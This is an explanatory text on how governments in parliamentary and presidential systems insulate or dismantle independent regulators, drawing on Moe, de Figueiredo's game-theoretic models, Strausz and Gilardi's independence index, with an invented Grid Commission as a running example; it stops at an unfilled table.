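# Political uncertainty and independent regulators in parliamentary democracies

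## Regulators, parliamentary majorities and changes of government

An independent regulatory agency is a public body with regulatory powers whose members are unelected and whose work elected politicians do not directly manage. Such agencies license companies, cap prices, inspect premises and impose fines. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) lists the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, the Bundeskartellamt (Germany's competition authority) and Britain's Financial Services Authority as prominent examples. The Financial Services Authority no longer exists, because a new government broke it up after the financial crisis.

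Politicians can abolish the independent regulators that they or their predecessors created. The ministers who set up an agency will eventually lose office, and their successors may want something quite different from it. Political uncertainty is the prospect that a government with different aims will take over and undo its predecessor's policies. One response is to insulate the agency with legal or practical barriers that make it harder for present and future politicians to control, change or abolish it. How well a barrier protects the agency depends largely on who has to agree to remove it.

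### An invented agency

Suppose a country with a British-style parliament has sold its electricity network to private companies. The governing party passes a statute creating a Grid Commission to cap what the companies may charge for the use of their lines. Ministers could have kept that job for themselves, but they give it to a board of five and write several protections into the statute.

Gilardi and Maggetti group such protections under four headings, and the Commission has some under each. The first covers the people in charge. Board members serve a single seven-year term, may hold no other public office, and can be removed only for misconduct. The second covers relations with politicians. The statute declares the Commission independent and allows only a court to overturn its decisions. The third covers money and organisation. The Commission is funded by a levy on the network companies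 and sets its own staff's salaries. The fourth covers the Commission's powers, which are to write rules, demand information and fine companies that break the cap.

Together, these provisions make up an agency's formal independence, which is set by its statute and is distinct from how freely it acts in practice. Researchers score statutes against a list of such provisions to produce an index of formal independence. Gilardi and Maggetti report a comparison of sixteen European regulators in which the link between formal independence and independence in practice was weak and statistically insignificant. Sweden's financial regulator had strong statutory protection but little independence in practice, while its German counterpart seemed freer than its statute would suggest.

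Four years after the Commission opens, the party that founded it loses a general election.

### How a majority makes a government

In a parliamentary system, voters choose only the legislature, and the executive comes from it, whereas voters in a presidential system also choose the chief executive separately. In Britain, the prime minister must be able to command the confidence of the House of Commons, the elected chamber, according to the Institute for Government's *Appointment of prime ministers and the role of the King*. If one party wins a clear majority, its leader becomes prime minister, and a defeated prime minister resigns the morning after the election.

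The same majority then keeps the government in office, and can change its leader without a general election. In 2022 the Conservatives did this twice within two months, replacing Boris Johnson with Liz Truss and then Truss with Rishi Sunak. When no party has a majority, the parties bargain. They may form a coalition and divide the ministries, or a smaller party may stay outside the government but promise to support it on budgets and motions of confidence. Gordon Brown resigned five days after the election of May 2010, once it was clear that the Liberal Democrats were more likely to join the Conservatives than Labour.

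So the people who run the ministries also lead the majority that makes the law. Political scientists call this a Westminster system when one party usually controls both the ministries and the majority. A minister in such a system who dislikes the Grid Commission can get the votes for a new statute from their own side, and need not persuade a rival institution to act against it.

### What the new ministers can do

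The incoming government has promised cheaper electricity and thinks the Commission is too lenient with the companies. It could weaken the Commission in five ways, the mildest of which leaves the statute unchanged.

Ministers can also try to replace a regulator's head. The Commission's chair can be dismissed only for misconduct, but a chair who has lost ministers' confidence may still resign under pressure from them. Something similar happened in January 2025 at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers and monopolies. According to the BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair*, ministers in the Labour government elected the previous July forced out Marcus Bokkerink, chair since 2022, because they were not convinced that the regulator was focused enough on growth. Formally, Bokkerink resigned and the business secretary accepted his resignation, according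 to UK Parliament's *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025). Ministers did not need a vote in Parliament to remove him or to appoint an interim successor, Doug Gurr, whom the government presented in *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025) as someone who would lead the regulator in support of growth.

The second way is to cut the budget. The Grid Commission is funded by a levy, so this takes an amendment, but a short clause capping the levy would be enough. An agency that loses half its staff keeps all its legal powers but uses fewer of them. Ministers can also narrow an agency's powers, for example by removing its right to impose fines or by requiring their approval for each price cap.

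The motive for a merger is harder to judge. A merger ends the chair's post and puts the old agency's work under new priorities, but the government may only want a tidier structure. The British government, for example, plans to replace Ofwat, the economic regulator of the water companies, with a single body that will also take in work from the Environment Agency, Natural England and the Drinking Water Inspectorate. The Morning Star's *New water 'super-regulator' must retain specialist roles, Unison says* reports that Unison, a trade union, fears weaker environmental protection if some functions end up outside the new body. The EFRA Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, was still waiting for the bill in November 2026. Its *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026) asked the government to secure the new regulator's independence, but the committee was worried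 about closeness to the water companies rather than to ministers.

Finally, the new majority can repeal the statute, and the Commission ceases to exist.

Repeal and the cutting of powers are forms of de-delegation, a change in formal rules that abolishes an agency, cuts its powers or adds controls over it. Getting a chair to step down is not de-delegation because it changes no formal rule, so counting only amended statutes misses some of what governments do to agencies.

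In Britain, a single Act allowed nearly all of these changes. The Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition that took office in 2010 reviewed more than 900 public bodies, most of them not regulators. It planned to abolish 199, merge 120 and substantially reform another 176, according to the Cabinet Office's *Public bodies reform reports*. To carry out these plans, Parliament passed the Public Bodies Act 2011, which let ministers act by order, without a new Act for each body. The Cabinet Office's official notes, *Public Bodies Act 2011* (2011), describe separate powers to abolish a body, merge it, alter its governance (for example by requiring a minister's permission to hire staff), change its funding, and modify or transfer its functions.

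Under the Act, ministers could make orders only about the bodies it listed, and they had to consult first and get the approval of both Houses of Parliament for every order. Certain functions had to remain free of ministerial control, and the power over each listed body lapsed after five years. These limits applied only to ministerial orders, so Parliament could still abolish a body in the usual way, by passing a statute.

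### Whose consent repeal needs

The founders of the Grid Commission might have tried to block that route too, with a clause requiring a two-thirds vote to abolish it. In Britain the clause would fail because, under the principle of parliamentary sovereignty, no Parliament can pass laws that later Parliaments cannot change (UK Parliament, *Parliament's authority*). Young (2023) explains in *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty* that the principle covers how Parliament legislates as well as what it enacts, so a simple majority could repeal the two-thirds rule and then abolish the Commission. British courts treat some Acts as "constitutional statutes", which a later Act cannot override merely by contradicting them, but Parliament can still override them if it states its intention clearly.

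Entrenchment means protecting a rule so that an ordinary parliamentary majority cannot change it. In Young's account, full entrenchment in Britain would require a constitution made by some process other than ordinary legislation, perhaps one that Parliament could amend only by a two-thirds majority or with the consent of the devolved legislatures. Without such a constitution, Parliament, the courts and the government can together make certain principles harder to overturn, mostly by making it more politically damaging to do so.

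Without entrenchment, an agency is safe as long as at least one veto player opposes repealing its statute. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person, party or institution whose agreement is needed to change the law. Tsebelis's model is geometric, and a single line from 0 to 10 can illustrate it. At 0 there is no Commission and the minister sets prices, while at 10 there is a Commission over which ministers have no power. The founding statute is at 8. Each veto player has a preferred point and will vote for any change that brings the law closer to it.

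Take a single-party Westminster majority whose favourite point is 2. It is the only veto player, so the law moves to 2. (The unelected House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot block them.)

In a multiparty coalition, the same party needs its partner's votes. If the partner's preferred position is 7, it will accept only changes that fall between 6 and 8, so the party can weaken the Commission only slightly, if at all. The partner can also threaten to leave the government, which makes bypassing it risky.

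A president who faces a separately elected legislature may be unable to change the law. If the law is at 8, the president is at 2 and the legislature's majority is at 9, the president will only accept a move down and the majority will only accept a move up, so the law stays at 8 however large the president's election victory was. Where the legislature has two chambers, as in the United States, both must pass a repeal. In 1994, Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell based a comparison of presidential and parliamentary government on this contrast between the United States and Britain.

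Tsebelis shows that an extra veto player can never widen the range of possible changes. But it may not narrow the range by much, depending on how far apart the players' preferences are. A president whose own party controls the legislature and agrees with the president about the Commission can repeal its statute almost as easily as a British prime minister could. A coalition carried out the cull of 2010, and having two parties in government did not save the 199 bodies on its list.

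### Reassuring investors, binding successors

In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, Gilardi (2005) distinguishes two easily confused motives a government may have for giving up control.

One reason to create an independent regulator is to reassure outsiders, especially investors. A network company has to spend heavily before it earns anything, and it cannot move its pylons elsewhere if the terms get worse. Spiller, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, points out that once the lines are up, a government can win votes by forcing charges below the cost of replacing them. Investors who expect this don't invest. When Jamaica became independent in 1962, its government told the island's telephone company that it wanted to renegotiate the licence and would allow no more price increases, and the company's owner stopped investing. Such a government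 lacks credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be difficult or damaging for the government. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, traced the same risk through the telephone industries of five countries and linked it to their political institutions. An independent regulator is one remedy, but Spiller adds that a regulator with a vague mandate could itself bankrupt a company, so investors also want limits on its discretion.

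The other motive is to bind successors, and it can apply even when no investors are involved. For example, a government might insulate a food safety agency only because it expects the opposition to severely weaken it. A party certain of winning every future election would not have this motive, but it might still need to reassure investors.

Whatever the motive, insulation also constrains the government that creates it. The Grid Commission can immediately refuse its own founders a price cut before an election. If they lose and then return after one term, they face a board they cannot direct, with members their opponents may have chosen. Gilardi concludes that insulation has little appeal where governments fall often and return soon, because a party will often be constrained by the insulation it created. It makes more sense for a party that faces defeat and a long time in opposition.

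### The spread across Western Europe

Independent regulators have a long history in the United States. In Europe, only a few existed in the early 1980s, mainly in finance. Their number rose sharply from the mid-1980s and kept rising through the 1990s. Gilardi followed seventeen countries up to 2002 in seven fields: telecommunications, electricity, financial markets, competition, food safety, pharmaceuticals and the environment. Of the 117 country-field pairs in the analysis, 77 had acquired an independent regulator. Governments set up these regulators more often to regulate prices and market entry than to protect health or the environment, and gave those in energy, telecommunications and finance more formal independence.

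Governments created the agencies as they privatised state monopolies and opened them to competitors. Many governments sold only part of what they owned. In 1999 eight of the fifteen members of the European Union still held most of the shares in their former telephone monopoly, so a new competitor could face rules written by its rival's owner. A European directive of 1997 required any state that kept significant ownership or control of a telecommunications operator to separate regulation from ownership. Creating an independent agency was the obvious way to comply, though the directive did not explicitly require one.

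Imitation also helped spread these agencies. Gilardi and Maggetti describe how governments at first had to justify creating an independent regulator but later, at least for utilities, had to justify not creating one. This makes it harder to explain the agencies by political uncertainty, because a government that copied its neighbours or was complying with a directive may not have thought about losing the next election.

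## Why a Westminster government might not insulate an agency

A government that thinks about losing the next election has a motive to protect its agencies, but it may lack the means. Terry Moe described the motive in *Political Institutions: The Neglected Side of the Story* (1990) and in essays from the same years. In *The Institutional Foundations of Democratic Government* (1994), Moe and Caldwell concluded that governments have the means in presidential systems but not in parliamentary ones.

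### Temporary power and durable laws

Moe starts from the fact that people who win public power do not own the agencies they create. They can give an agency any structure they like, but it answers to whoever holds office, and one day that will be an opponent. Rui de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, quotes a 1991 essay in which Moe wrote that new officeholders would have "every legal right to destroy or undermine" their predecessors' creations. The winners in Moe's account are mostly interest groups, such as environmentalists or business associations, whose allies in the legislature build the agencies they ask for. The argument applies equally well to a political party.

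Anyone who expects to lose power will therefore accept some drawbacks now in exchange for protection later. Moe lists several ways to protect an agency. The statute can fix its mandate and procedures in such detail that nobody can redirect it. The founders can also staff the agency with professionals, who tend to defend their own autonomy, or place it in a friendly part of the government. They can limit political oversight and give the courts a larger role. These measures also restrict the founders and make the agency slower and clumsier. Moe thought that winners would accept designs they would never choose on technical grounds, and cited the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission in the United States. Environmentalists and consumer groups had spent most of their history shut out of power and could not expect to hold it for long.

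These devices are worthwhile only where laws are hard to repeal. Moe and Caldwell find that this is true in the United States, where new laws are very hard to pass and therefore just as hard to reverse. In a passage that de Figueiredo quotes, they call a law's survival "virtually guaranteed". Under a Westminster majority, however, founders who insulate their agency give up some control over it and gain nothing lasting.

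Moe and Caldwell compared each system of government to a genetic code that largely determines what kind of bureaucracy a country will have. They predicted that American agencies would have detailed mandates, elaborate procedures and frequent review by judges. The design of these agencies would also include concessions to opponents, because a bill's supporters usually need some of their opponents' votes. De Figueiredo mentions Moe's example of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace safety regulator. Labour groups had to concede parts of its design to business to get it created, and the concessions crippled it. A Westminster government does not need the opposition's votes, so Moe and Caldwell expected its agencies to be simpler and easier for ministers to direct. Konstant (2025), in *Controlling Administrative Power Under Systems of Separation of Powers*, uses constitutional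 theory to reach much the same expectation, that a president and a legislature will each try to micromanage the bureaucracy, while a prime minister and cabinet will control it almost alone.

On this reasoning, the founders of the Grid Commission gave up too much for the protection they got. Their protective clauses would do almost nothing to bind a hostile successor government, though they might still reassure investors or make interference slower and more visible.

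The argument's reach beyond Britain depends on how common single-party majorities are. Argelina Figueiredo (2004), in *Resenha de estudos sobre o Executivo*, a Brazilian review of research on executives, objects that Moe treated control by a majority party as a defining feature of parliamentary government. But according to figures she takes from Cheibub, Przeworski and Saiegh, only 43.2 per cent of parliamentary governments between 1946 and 1999 had a majority party in the legislature, against 55.5 per cent in presidential countries. Most parliamentary governments thus needed another party's votes to repeal a statute. Scholars dispute whether a coalition partner protects an agency as well as a separately elected president or chamber would.

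The argument is therefore strongest for Westminster systems and weaker for parliamentary democracies in general. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) make the same distinction, expecting agencies to have shorter lives where two large, cohesive parties alternate in office. Founders can also lose power between elections. Argelina Figueiredo cites a study of 21 parliamentary democracies from 1946 to 1995 in which 38 per cent of changes in the prime minister's party happened without an election.

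### A statute that survives and a commissioner who does not

American laws are less durable than the "virtually guaranteed" claim about presidential systems implies, and de Figueiredo's own paper contains a counterexample. Republicans raised tariffs in 1890, Democrats cut them in 1894, and Republicans raised them again in 1897. Democrats cut them in 1913, and Republicans raised them in 1922 and again in 1930. One party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress each time, so the separation of powers did not protect the old tariffs.

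A president may also get round a statute that nobody has repealed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices competition and consumer protection, and since 1914 its statute has let presidents dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, one of its Democratic appointees, without alleging any of the three. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the only reason Slaughter received was that her continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. A lower court held the dismissal unlawful, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision on President Franklin Roosevelt's attempt to dismiss another FTC commissioner.

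On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the dismissal was lawful. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it" (quoted in Schonfeld, *Supreme Court strengthens Trump's firing power at independent agencies*, 2026). Schonfeld expects the decision to affect roughly two dozen agencies run by boards or commissions, in fields from labour disputes and credit unions to product recalls. The Court made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve (World Socialist Web Site, *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies*, 2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that neither the people, nor Congress, nor the Constitution had given the president this firing power.

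Moe and Caldwell were right that the FTC's statute would be hard to repeal, and Congress had left it in place for more than a century. The protection failed anyway, because the Court would not enforce it against a president. The FTC's founders had in effect relied on judges to uphold what Congress had written, as well as on the difficulty of repeal, and the argument from separated powers covers only the latter.

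A president still needs an Act of Congress to abolish the FTC or rewrite its legal powers, but a new president can now remove its commissioners and use the same powers for other ends. This partly reverses the contrast with Britain. Where a British statute permits dismissal only for misconduct, ministers have to get it amended or press for a resignation. An American president needs to do neither at about two dozen agencies, because the equivalent clause no longer binds.

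Several scholars had anticipated something like this. Konstant, whose dissertation appeared a year before the ruling, argues that presidents' control over agencies has grown to resemble that of prime ministers, as presidents have reorganised agencies, appointed and removed their heads, controlled budgets and centralised decisions. Konstant also argues that judges who prefer to decide as little as possible encourage presidents to claim more power. Moe's later work with Howell, in *Presidential Studies Quarterly*, supplies part of the explanation. They argued that presidents gain power because the Constitution does not specify what they may do alone, that they have every incentive to exploit this, and that neither Congress nor the courts are likely to stop them. If so, a law can give the agency it created little protection even when the law itself is safe from repeal.

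Congress could fall back on another of Moe's devices, the detailed mandate. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, suggests in *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* that specific mandates, limits on rule changes and consistent analytical standards can partly replace protection from dismissal. A detailed mandate is effective at stopping new commissioners from doing what the law forbids, but much less effective at making them investigate anyone. A commission full of the president's allies could follow its mandate exactly while bringing very few cases.

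### Why rivals might spare each other's agencies

If statutes cannot insulate agencies in a Westminster system, each new government could legally dismantle the ones its predecessor created. In a 2002 paper in the *American Political Science Review*, De Figueiredo uses game theory to show why parties might hold back, and reverses part of Moe's argument.

The simpler of the two models, the reciprocity game, has two groups, which can stand for two parties. In each period a random draw, representing an election, puts one of them in office. That party carries out its own programme and, if its rival's programme is in place, also decides whether to overturn it. The game goes on indefinitely, and neither party can insulate its programme. De Figueiredo notes that this describes a parliamentary system better than a presidential one.

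The following simplified example uses de Figueiredo's pay-offs with different letters. A party gets 1 in a period when only its own programme is in force and 0 when only its rival's is. When both programmes are in force as a lasting compromise, each party gets b, a number between 0 and 1. The party's chance of holding office in any future period is p. Parties care less about the future than the present, so a pay-off one period ahead counts for a fraction d of the same pay-off now.

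Suppose that each party leaves the other's programme alone as long as the other has always done the same, and that a single act of demolition ends the truce for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. A party in office that overturns its rival's programme gets 1 at once. From then on it gets 1 only in the periods when it holds office, because the rival now demolishes too. Its expected total is

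1 + dp / (1 − d).

If it holds back, and both sides keep the truce, it gets b in every period, for a total of

b / (1 − d).

Holding back is at least as good when b is at least 1 − d(1 − p). Both parties must meet this condition for the truce to hold. It is harder to meet for the party that is more likely to win, so the truce depends on whether that party meets it.

With d = 0.9 and even odds of winning, the threshold is 0.55, so a compromise has to give each party a little over half of what it would get from having its own way. If one party wins 80 per cent of the time, its threshold rises to 0.82, because it will usually be in office and has little to fear from retaliation. The weaker party would accept 0.28, but the compromise still fails if the stronger party prefers to demolish it. Less patient parties also demand more. At even odds, lowering d to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.55 to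 0.75.

The threshold never falls to one half, however patient the parties are. A compromise that splits a fixed prize evenly therefore cannot hold, so stability itself must bring some gain. De Figueiredo suggests that the parties may dislike risk, that a policy may work better if nobody keeps changing it, or that the parties may care about different things, so each can concede what matters less to it. The Grid Commission plausibly offers such a gain, since companies that expect the rules to last will invest more whichever party is in power.

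Moe argued that uncertainty about holding power drives groups to protect their agencies. De Figueiredo finds that uncertainty makes restraint easier, though this depends largely on how uncertainty is defined. In the model, uncertainty is greatest when both sides are equally likely to win. If uncertainty instead means a government's own chance of losing office, the result is more mixed. A government that becomes more likely to lose becomes more willing to hold back, but its rival, now more likely to win, becomes less willing. De Figueiredo concedes in a footnote that defining uncertainty as a falling chance of victory would confirm Moe's intuition.

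Parties restrain themselves because power is balanced between them and each expects the other to hold office soon, not because election results are random. De Figueiredo also considers two parties that are certain to alternate in office. With d = 0.9, their threshold would be about 0.53, slightly lower than the 0.55 that applies when a fair coin decides each election. When the parties alternate, one that demolishes knows the other will punish it in the next period, whereas in the random game it may hold office for several periods first.

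The same reasoning applies when the parties disagree along a single line, such as the Grid Commission's earlier scale from ministerial control at 0 to full independence at 10. If one party prefers 0 and the other 10, and each party's displeasure grows with the square of its distance from the law, De Figueiredo's formulas can be used to find the compromises that both would leave alone. With d = 0.9 and even odds, these run from about 3.3 to 6.7. A statute at 5 can therefore last, but the party at 0 would rather repeal a statute at 8 and risk losing later elections. If that party has an 80 per cent chance of winning each election, the range narrows and moves closer to 0, running from about 1.5 to 4.2.

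This implies different advice from Moe's for the founders of an agency in a Westminster system. Extra layers of statutory protection push the law towards 10 and may make the next government more likely to scrap the whole arrangement. An agency that the opposition can accept has better prospects, even if its statute scores low on an index of formal independence. The advice assumes that the opposition cares about the future and expects its own behaviour in office to affect what happens to its programmes afterwards.

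Surprisingly, separated powers make restraint harder. De Figueiredo extends the game to several institutions, and a party must control all of them to change policy. The table, calculated from de Figueiredo's formulas, shows the smallest b at which the stronger party will hold back when d = 0.9. In the right-hand column, a party must win two institutions in separate elections, with the same odds in each.

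| Stronger party's chance of winning each election | One institution | Two institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

If a party overturns its rival's programme, its own stays in force whenever control is split, so the rival has fewer chances to retaliate. The stronger party gains most from this. With two institutions and an 80 per cent chance of winning each, it would refuse almost any compromise. The obstacles that make an American law hard to repeal also give a party less reason to leave an opponent's law alone when it can repeal it.

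The model shows only when restraint could hold, so it doesn't establish that British parties do spare each other's agencies. Repeated games of this kind have many possible outcomes, and one is always that the parties keep dismantling each other's agencies. The model also assumes that each party knows exactly what the other has done and will do, and that parties remember past conduct even after their leaders change. De Figueiredo relaxes the grim trigger and shows that the pattern survives if parties retaliate for a limited number of periods, which is a more realistic threat. The paper draws its evidence from American radio and tariffs and examines no parliamentary case.

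Restraint is also hard to identify from the records, because an agency may survive a change of government whether the new ministers fear retaliation, like the agency, or are too busy to deal with it. If they are restrained by fear of retaliation, that restraint should at least be more common where elections are close, and should break down when one party expects to stay in office for a long time.

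### Who insulates when insulation works

De Figueiredo's second model, the insulation game, adds the option that Moe had in mind. The first time a party takes office, it can insulate its programme so that its rival can never remove it. The rules that protect the programme also make it work worse, so it is worth less. Let k be the share of its value that an insulated programme keeps.

The weaker party will often accept a less valuable programme in return for insulation. To continue the simplified example, suppose that the weaker party has a 20 per cent chance of office, that d = 0.9 and b = 0.6, and that insulation destroys half the programme's value. Without insulation, the party has its programme in the current period and, on average, in one of every five later periods, for an expected total of 2.8. With insulation, the programme is worth half as much but runs in every period, alone when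 the party is in office and alongside its rival's when it is not, for an expected total of about 3.6. Insulation would benefit this party as long as the programme kept more than about 39 per cent of its value.

By insulating its agencies, the stronger party would give up half the value of a programme that it expects to be in force four-fifths of the time without insulation, so it leaves them unprotected and relies on winning elections. If the odds are even and insulation still removes half the programme's value, neither party insulates. The two could keep a truce, since 0.6 is above the 0.55 threshold from the reciprocity game.

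The result changes when insulation sacrifices less of a programme's value. If a protected programme keeps 90 per cent of its value, both parties will insulate at even odds. Once both programmes are protected, each party gets 0.54 per period, compared with 0.6 under a truce. Access to this kind of insulation can therefore leave both parties worse off than if neither had it.

De Figueiredo therefore corrects Moe's account of who insulates agencies. Close competition widens the range of costs of insulation over which both parties insulate, and also the range over which neither does. Lopsided competition can lead only one side to insulate, and that is the side that rarely wins. Moe's evidence came from environmentalists and consumer groups, who fit that description. He did not consider what their usual opponents in business would do when building their own agencies.

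Early radio regulation in the United States suggests an answer, because the coalition behind it did not expect to lose control and so designed the regulator for efficiency. In the 1920s stations were drowning out each other's signals, and broadcasters, listeners and religious groups all wanted the government to step in. The broadcasters led the campaign and had no organised opponent. The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission with wide discretion, limited mainly by an instruction to serve the public interest. Congress let individual commissioners decide on licences within their own zones, which sped up the work but made it easier for a hostile appointee to do damage. The Communications Act of 1934 moved these powers to a new Federal Communications Commission and kept judicial review narrow.

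In US tariff policy, the party that usually lost elections insulated its policy when it won. Republicans held both houses of Congress in eighteen of the thirty congresses from 1871 to 1931 and Democrats in only five, which explains why the Republicans saw no need for a truce. When the Democrats returned to power in the 1930s, they passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, which gave the president much of the control over tariffs. Presidents answer to the whole country and tend to favour freer trade than Congress does, so even a Republican president might preserve some of the Democrats' tariff cuts. The Republicans had never taken comparable steps to protect their own tariffs.

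Both cases fit the model, but de Figueiredo chose them to illustrate it and does not test it systematically. De Figueiredo also suggests that a group's weakness could be self-reinforcing. If only weak groups insulate their agencies, then only their programmes are burdened by rigid procedures, and voters may conclude that these groups govern badly.

In the insulation game, a protected programme stays protected, although de Figueiredo reports similar results when protection lasts for a limited number of periods. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, American groups can expect less from the same legal devices. Commissioners' terms no longer offer much protection, so a group that rarely wins the presidency has less reason to accept their drawbacks. In a Westminster system, the party that rarely wins wants insulation just as much but cannot get it by statute. Restraint will not help it either, because its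 dominant rival has little to fear from it. Agencies that such a party founds during a rare spell in office should therefore be the most exposed.

### What both parties could gain from a fixed regulator

A truce in the reciprocity game requires a gain from stability, and de Figueiredo assumes a value for that gain. Strausz (2017), in *Politically Induced Regulatory Risk and Independent Regulatory Agencies*, works out how such a gain could arise in the regulation of a monopoly such as an electricity network.

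In Strausz's model, two parties compete to regulate a firm that knows its own costs better than any regulator does. Both parties care about consumers and the firm's profits, but one gives profits more weight. The regulator chooses how much output to order from the firm if its costs are high. The more it orders, the more a low-cost firm could gain by pretending to have high costs, and the more the regulator has to pay it not to. The party that gives profits more weight minds this payment less, so it orders more output. A high-cost firm's output therefore depends on which party wins the election, and Strausz calls the resulting uncertainty regulatory risk.

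These swings hurt consumers, and through them both parties. Each extra unit is worth less to consumers than the one before, so they lose more when output is low than they gain when it is high. As an invented example, suppose x units are worth 10x − x²/2 to consumers. If output is 4 under one party and 6 under the other, the value is 32 or 42, which averages 37 if each party is equally likely to govern. A steady output of 5 is worth 37.5. Costs and payments in the model rise in proportion to output, so their averages are the same in both cases and the difference of 0.5 remains.

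Depending on the shape of consumer demand, average output may be higher or lower under the gamble than under a regulator who gives profits the average of the two parties' weights. The difference benefits the business-friendly party if output is higher under the gamble and the consumer-minded party if it is lower, and this gain may outweigh that party's loss from the swings. So at least one party always dislikes regulatory risk, but the other may like it. With linear demand, as in the invented example, both dislike it. A party that might otherwise like the risk dislikes it when its own chance of winning is high or when the two parties differ little.

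Strausz then lets the parties bargain before the election. They can agree to create an agency with a fixed weight on profits, and if they fail to agree, the winner sets the weight. Every efficient bargain removes the risk completely, even when one party likes the risk. This is because the parties can choose the weight that produces the same average output as leaving the decision to the election winner, rather than the average weight. Neither party is then worse off in terms of average output, and both avoid swings in output.

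The wish to avoid swings in policy gives parties a motive for creating an independent regulator that differs from Moe's, because it depends on not knowing who will win. As Strausz points out, the wish to bind a successor is strongest in a government that is certain to lose and so faces no uncertainty. Both sides can share the wish to avoid swings, so the regulator need not be a means for one side to constrain the other. Strausz offers the 1970 overhaul of the United States postal system as a real case, and argues that key features of its independent regulator match the model.

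Strausz's model leaves out much of what regulators do, such as gathering information, and nobody in it tries to capture the agency. More important for a Westminster system, it assumes that an agreement made before the election stays in force afterwards. In Strausz's analysis, a party in office does best when the regulator gives profits the same weight as the party does. The winner would therefore want to cancel the agreement immediately after the election, and a Westminster majority could do so.

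Strausz's bargain would then last only if the winner expected to suffer for breaking it, as in de Figueiredo's reciprocity game. If two parties had similar prospects, the savings from a steady regulator might be enough to make them keep the bargain. A party that expected to win four elections out of five would do better to set the regulator's priorities itself, unless the compromise gave it most of what it wanted.

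## Did European governments at risk of losing office delegate more?

Moe and Caldwell's argument implies that a government with a single controlling majority should not bother to insulate its agencies, however likely it is to lose office. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist then at the University of Lausanne, compared 106 regulators in seventeen West European countries. The regulators had more formal independence where governments of different political colours replaced each other fairly often, although the effect levelled off where turnover was very high. They also had more where there were few veto players, which is the opposite of what Moe and Caldwell's argument implies.

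### Scoring a statute

Gilardi measured formal independence with an index from 0 to 1, adapted from an older index for central banks. The index first appeared in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002), a test on 33 regulators.

The index consists of 21 questions about a regulator's statute, with each answer scored from 0 to 1. Six concern the head of the agency: the length of the term, who makes the appointment, the grounds for dismissal, whether the head may hold another government post, whether the term is renewable, and whether the statute requires the head to be independent. Another six cover the same points for the management board. Four concern relations with government and parliament, four concern money and organisation, and one concerns how far the agency shares its regulatory powers. Gilardi averages the answers within each of these five groups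 and then averages the five results. He considers any weighting arbitrary and chose equal weights as the simplest.

The invented Grid Commission would score very high. Suppose that one minister appoints its chair and members, its statute does not require them to be independent of politics, it sends ministers and Parliament an annual report for information only, and the national audit office checks its budget. The chair and the board would each score 0.58, relations with politicians 0.84, money and organisation 0.92, and powers 1. The average would be 0.78, compared with a highest score of 0.83 in Gilardi's data.

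Now suppose a new government amends the statute so that the minister can dismiss the chair and the board at will. The score falls by only about 0.04, because dismissal is one question in six for the chair and one in six for the board. If the amendment instead makes the Commission share its powers with the ministry, the score falls by 0.15, because the question about powers makes up a whole group. Yet a minister who wanted to change the Commission's decisions might well prefer the power to dismiss its members. The index is therefore better at separating regulators with many protections from those with few than at showing which protections matter most.

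Of the 106 cases, 23 score zero because the country had no separate regulator and a ministry did the job itself. The average score is 0.41 across all cases, but about 0.52 among the 83 with an agency. A low average for a country may therefore mean that its agencies are weak or that it has few of them.

Gilardi sent questionnaires to officials at the regulators because finding and reading the statutes of seventeen countries was impractical. The questions were factual, such as the length of a term, so officials had less room to give flattering answers, though they could still make mistakes.

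### Measuring the risk of replacement

A government that expects to fall has little to fear if similar parties will take over. Gilardi therefore uses replacement risk, a measure from the political scientist Robert Franzese that rises when governments fall sooner and when their party make-up varies more. It is the standard deviation of governments' left-right position over seven years, divided by the government's actual duration in years.

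In an invented example, parties range from 1 (left) to 5 (right). In one country, a party at 2 and a party at 4 alternate in office, and each government lasts four years. Over seven years, the standard deviation of the government's position is about 1, so replacement risk is about a quarter. In another country, governments fall every year but the same coalition always returns, so the standard deviation and the risk are both zero. Gilardi mentions Italy in the late 1970s and early 1980s as a real case of short-lived governments whose party make-up hardly changed. If governments fell every year and the parties at 2 and 4 swapped places each time, the risk would be about 1.

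In *The Same, But Different*, which compares regulators with central banks, Gilardi (2007) averaged each country's yearly values from 1960 to 2000. The averages range from 0.03 in Austria to 0.57 in France, with a mean of 0.25, roughly Norway's value.

Gilardi expected the most unstable countries to delegate somewhat less, because insulation appeals less to parties that expect to return to office soon. To allow for this, Gilardi included the square of replacement risk.

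### A steep rise and a slight fall

Gilardi's ordinary regression gives this prediction for a regulator's independence:

0.047 + 1.489r − 1.899r² − 0.063v + a bonus for the field

Here r is the country's replacement risk and v is its veto player score, which averages three existing measures and has zero close to the middle. The bonus is 0.324 for telecommunications and electricity, 0.220 for financial markets and competition, and zero for food safety, pharmaceuticals and the environment.

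The effect of replacement risk peaks at r = 1.489 / (2 × 1.899), or about 0.39. The table shows the predicted scores on either side of that peak for a country with an average veto-player score.

| Replacement risk | Telecoms and electricity | Finance and competition | Food, medicines, environment |
|---|---|---|---|
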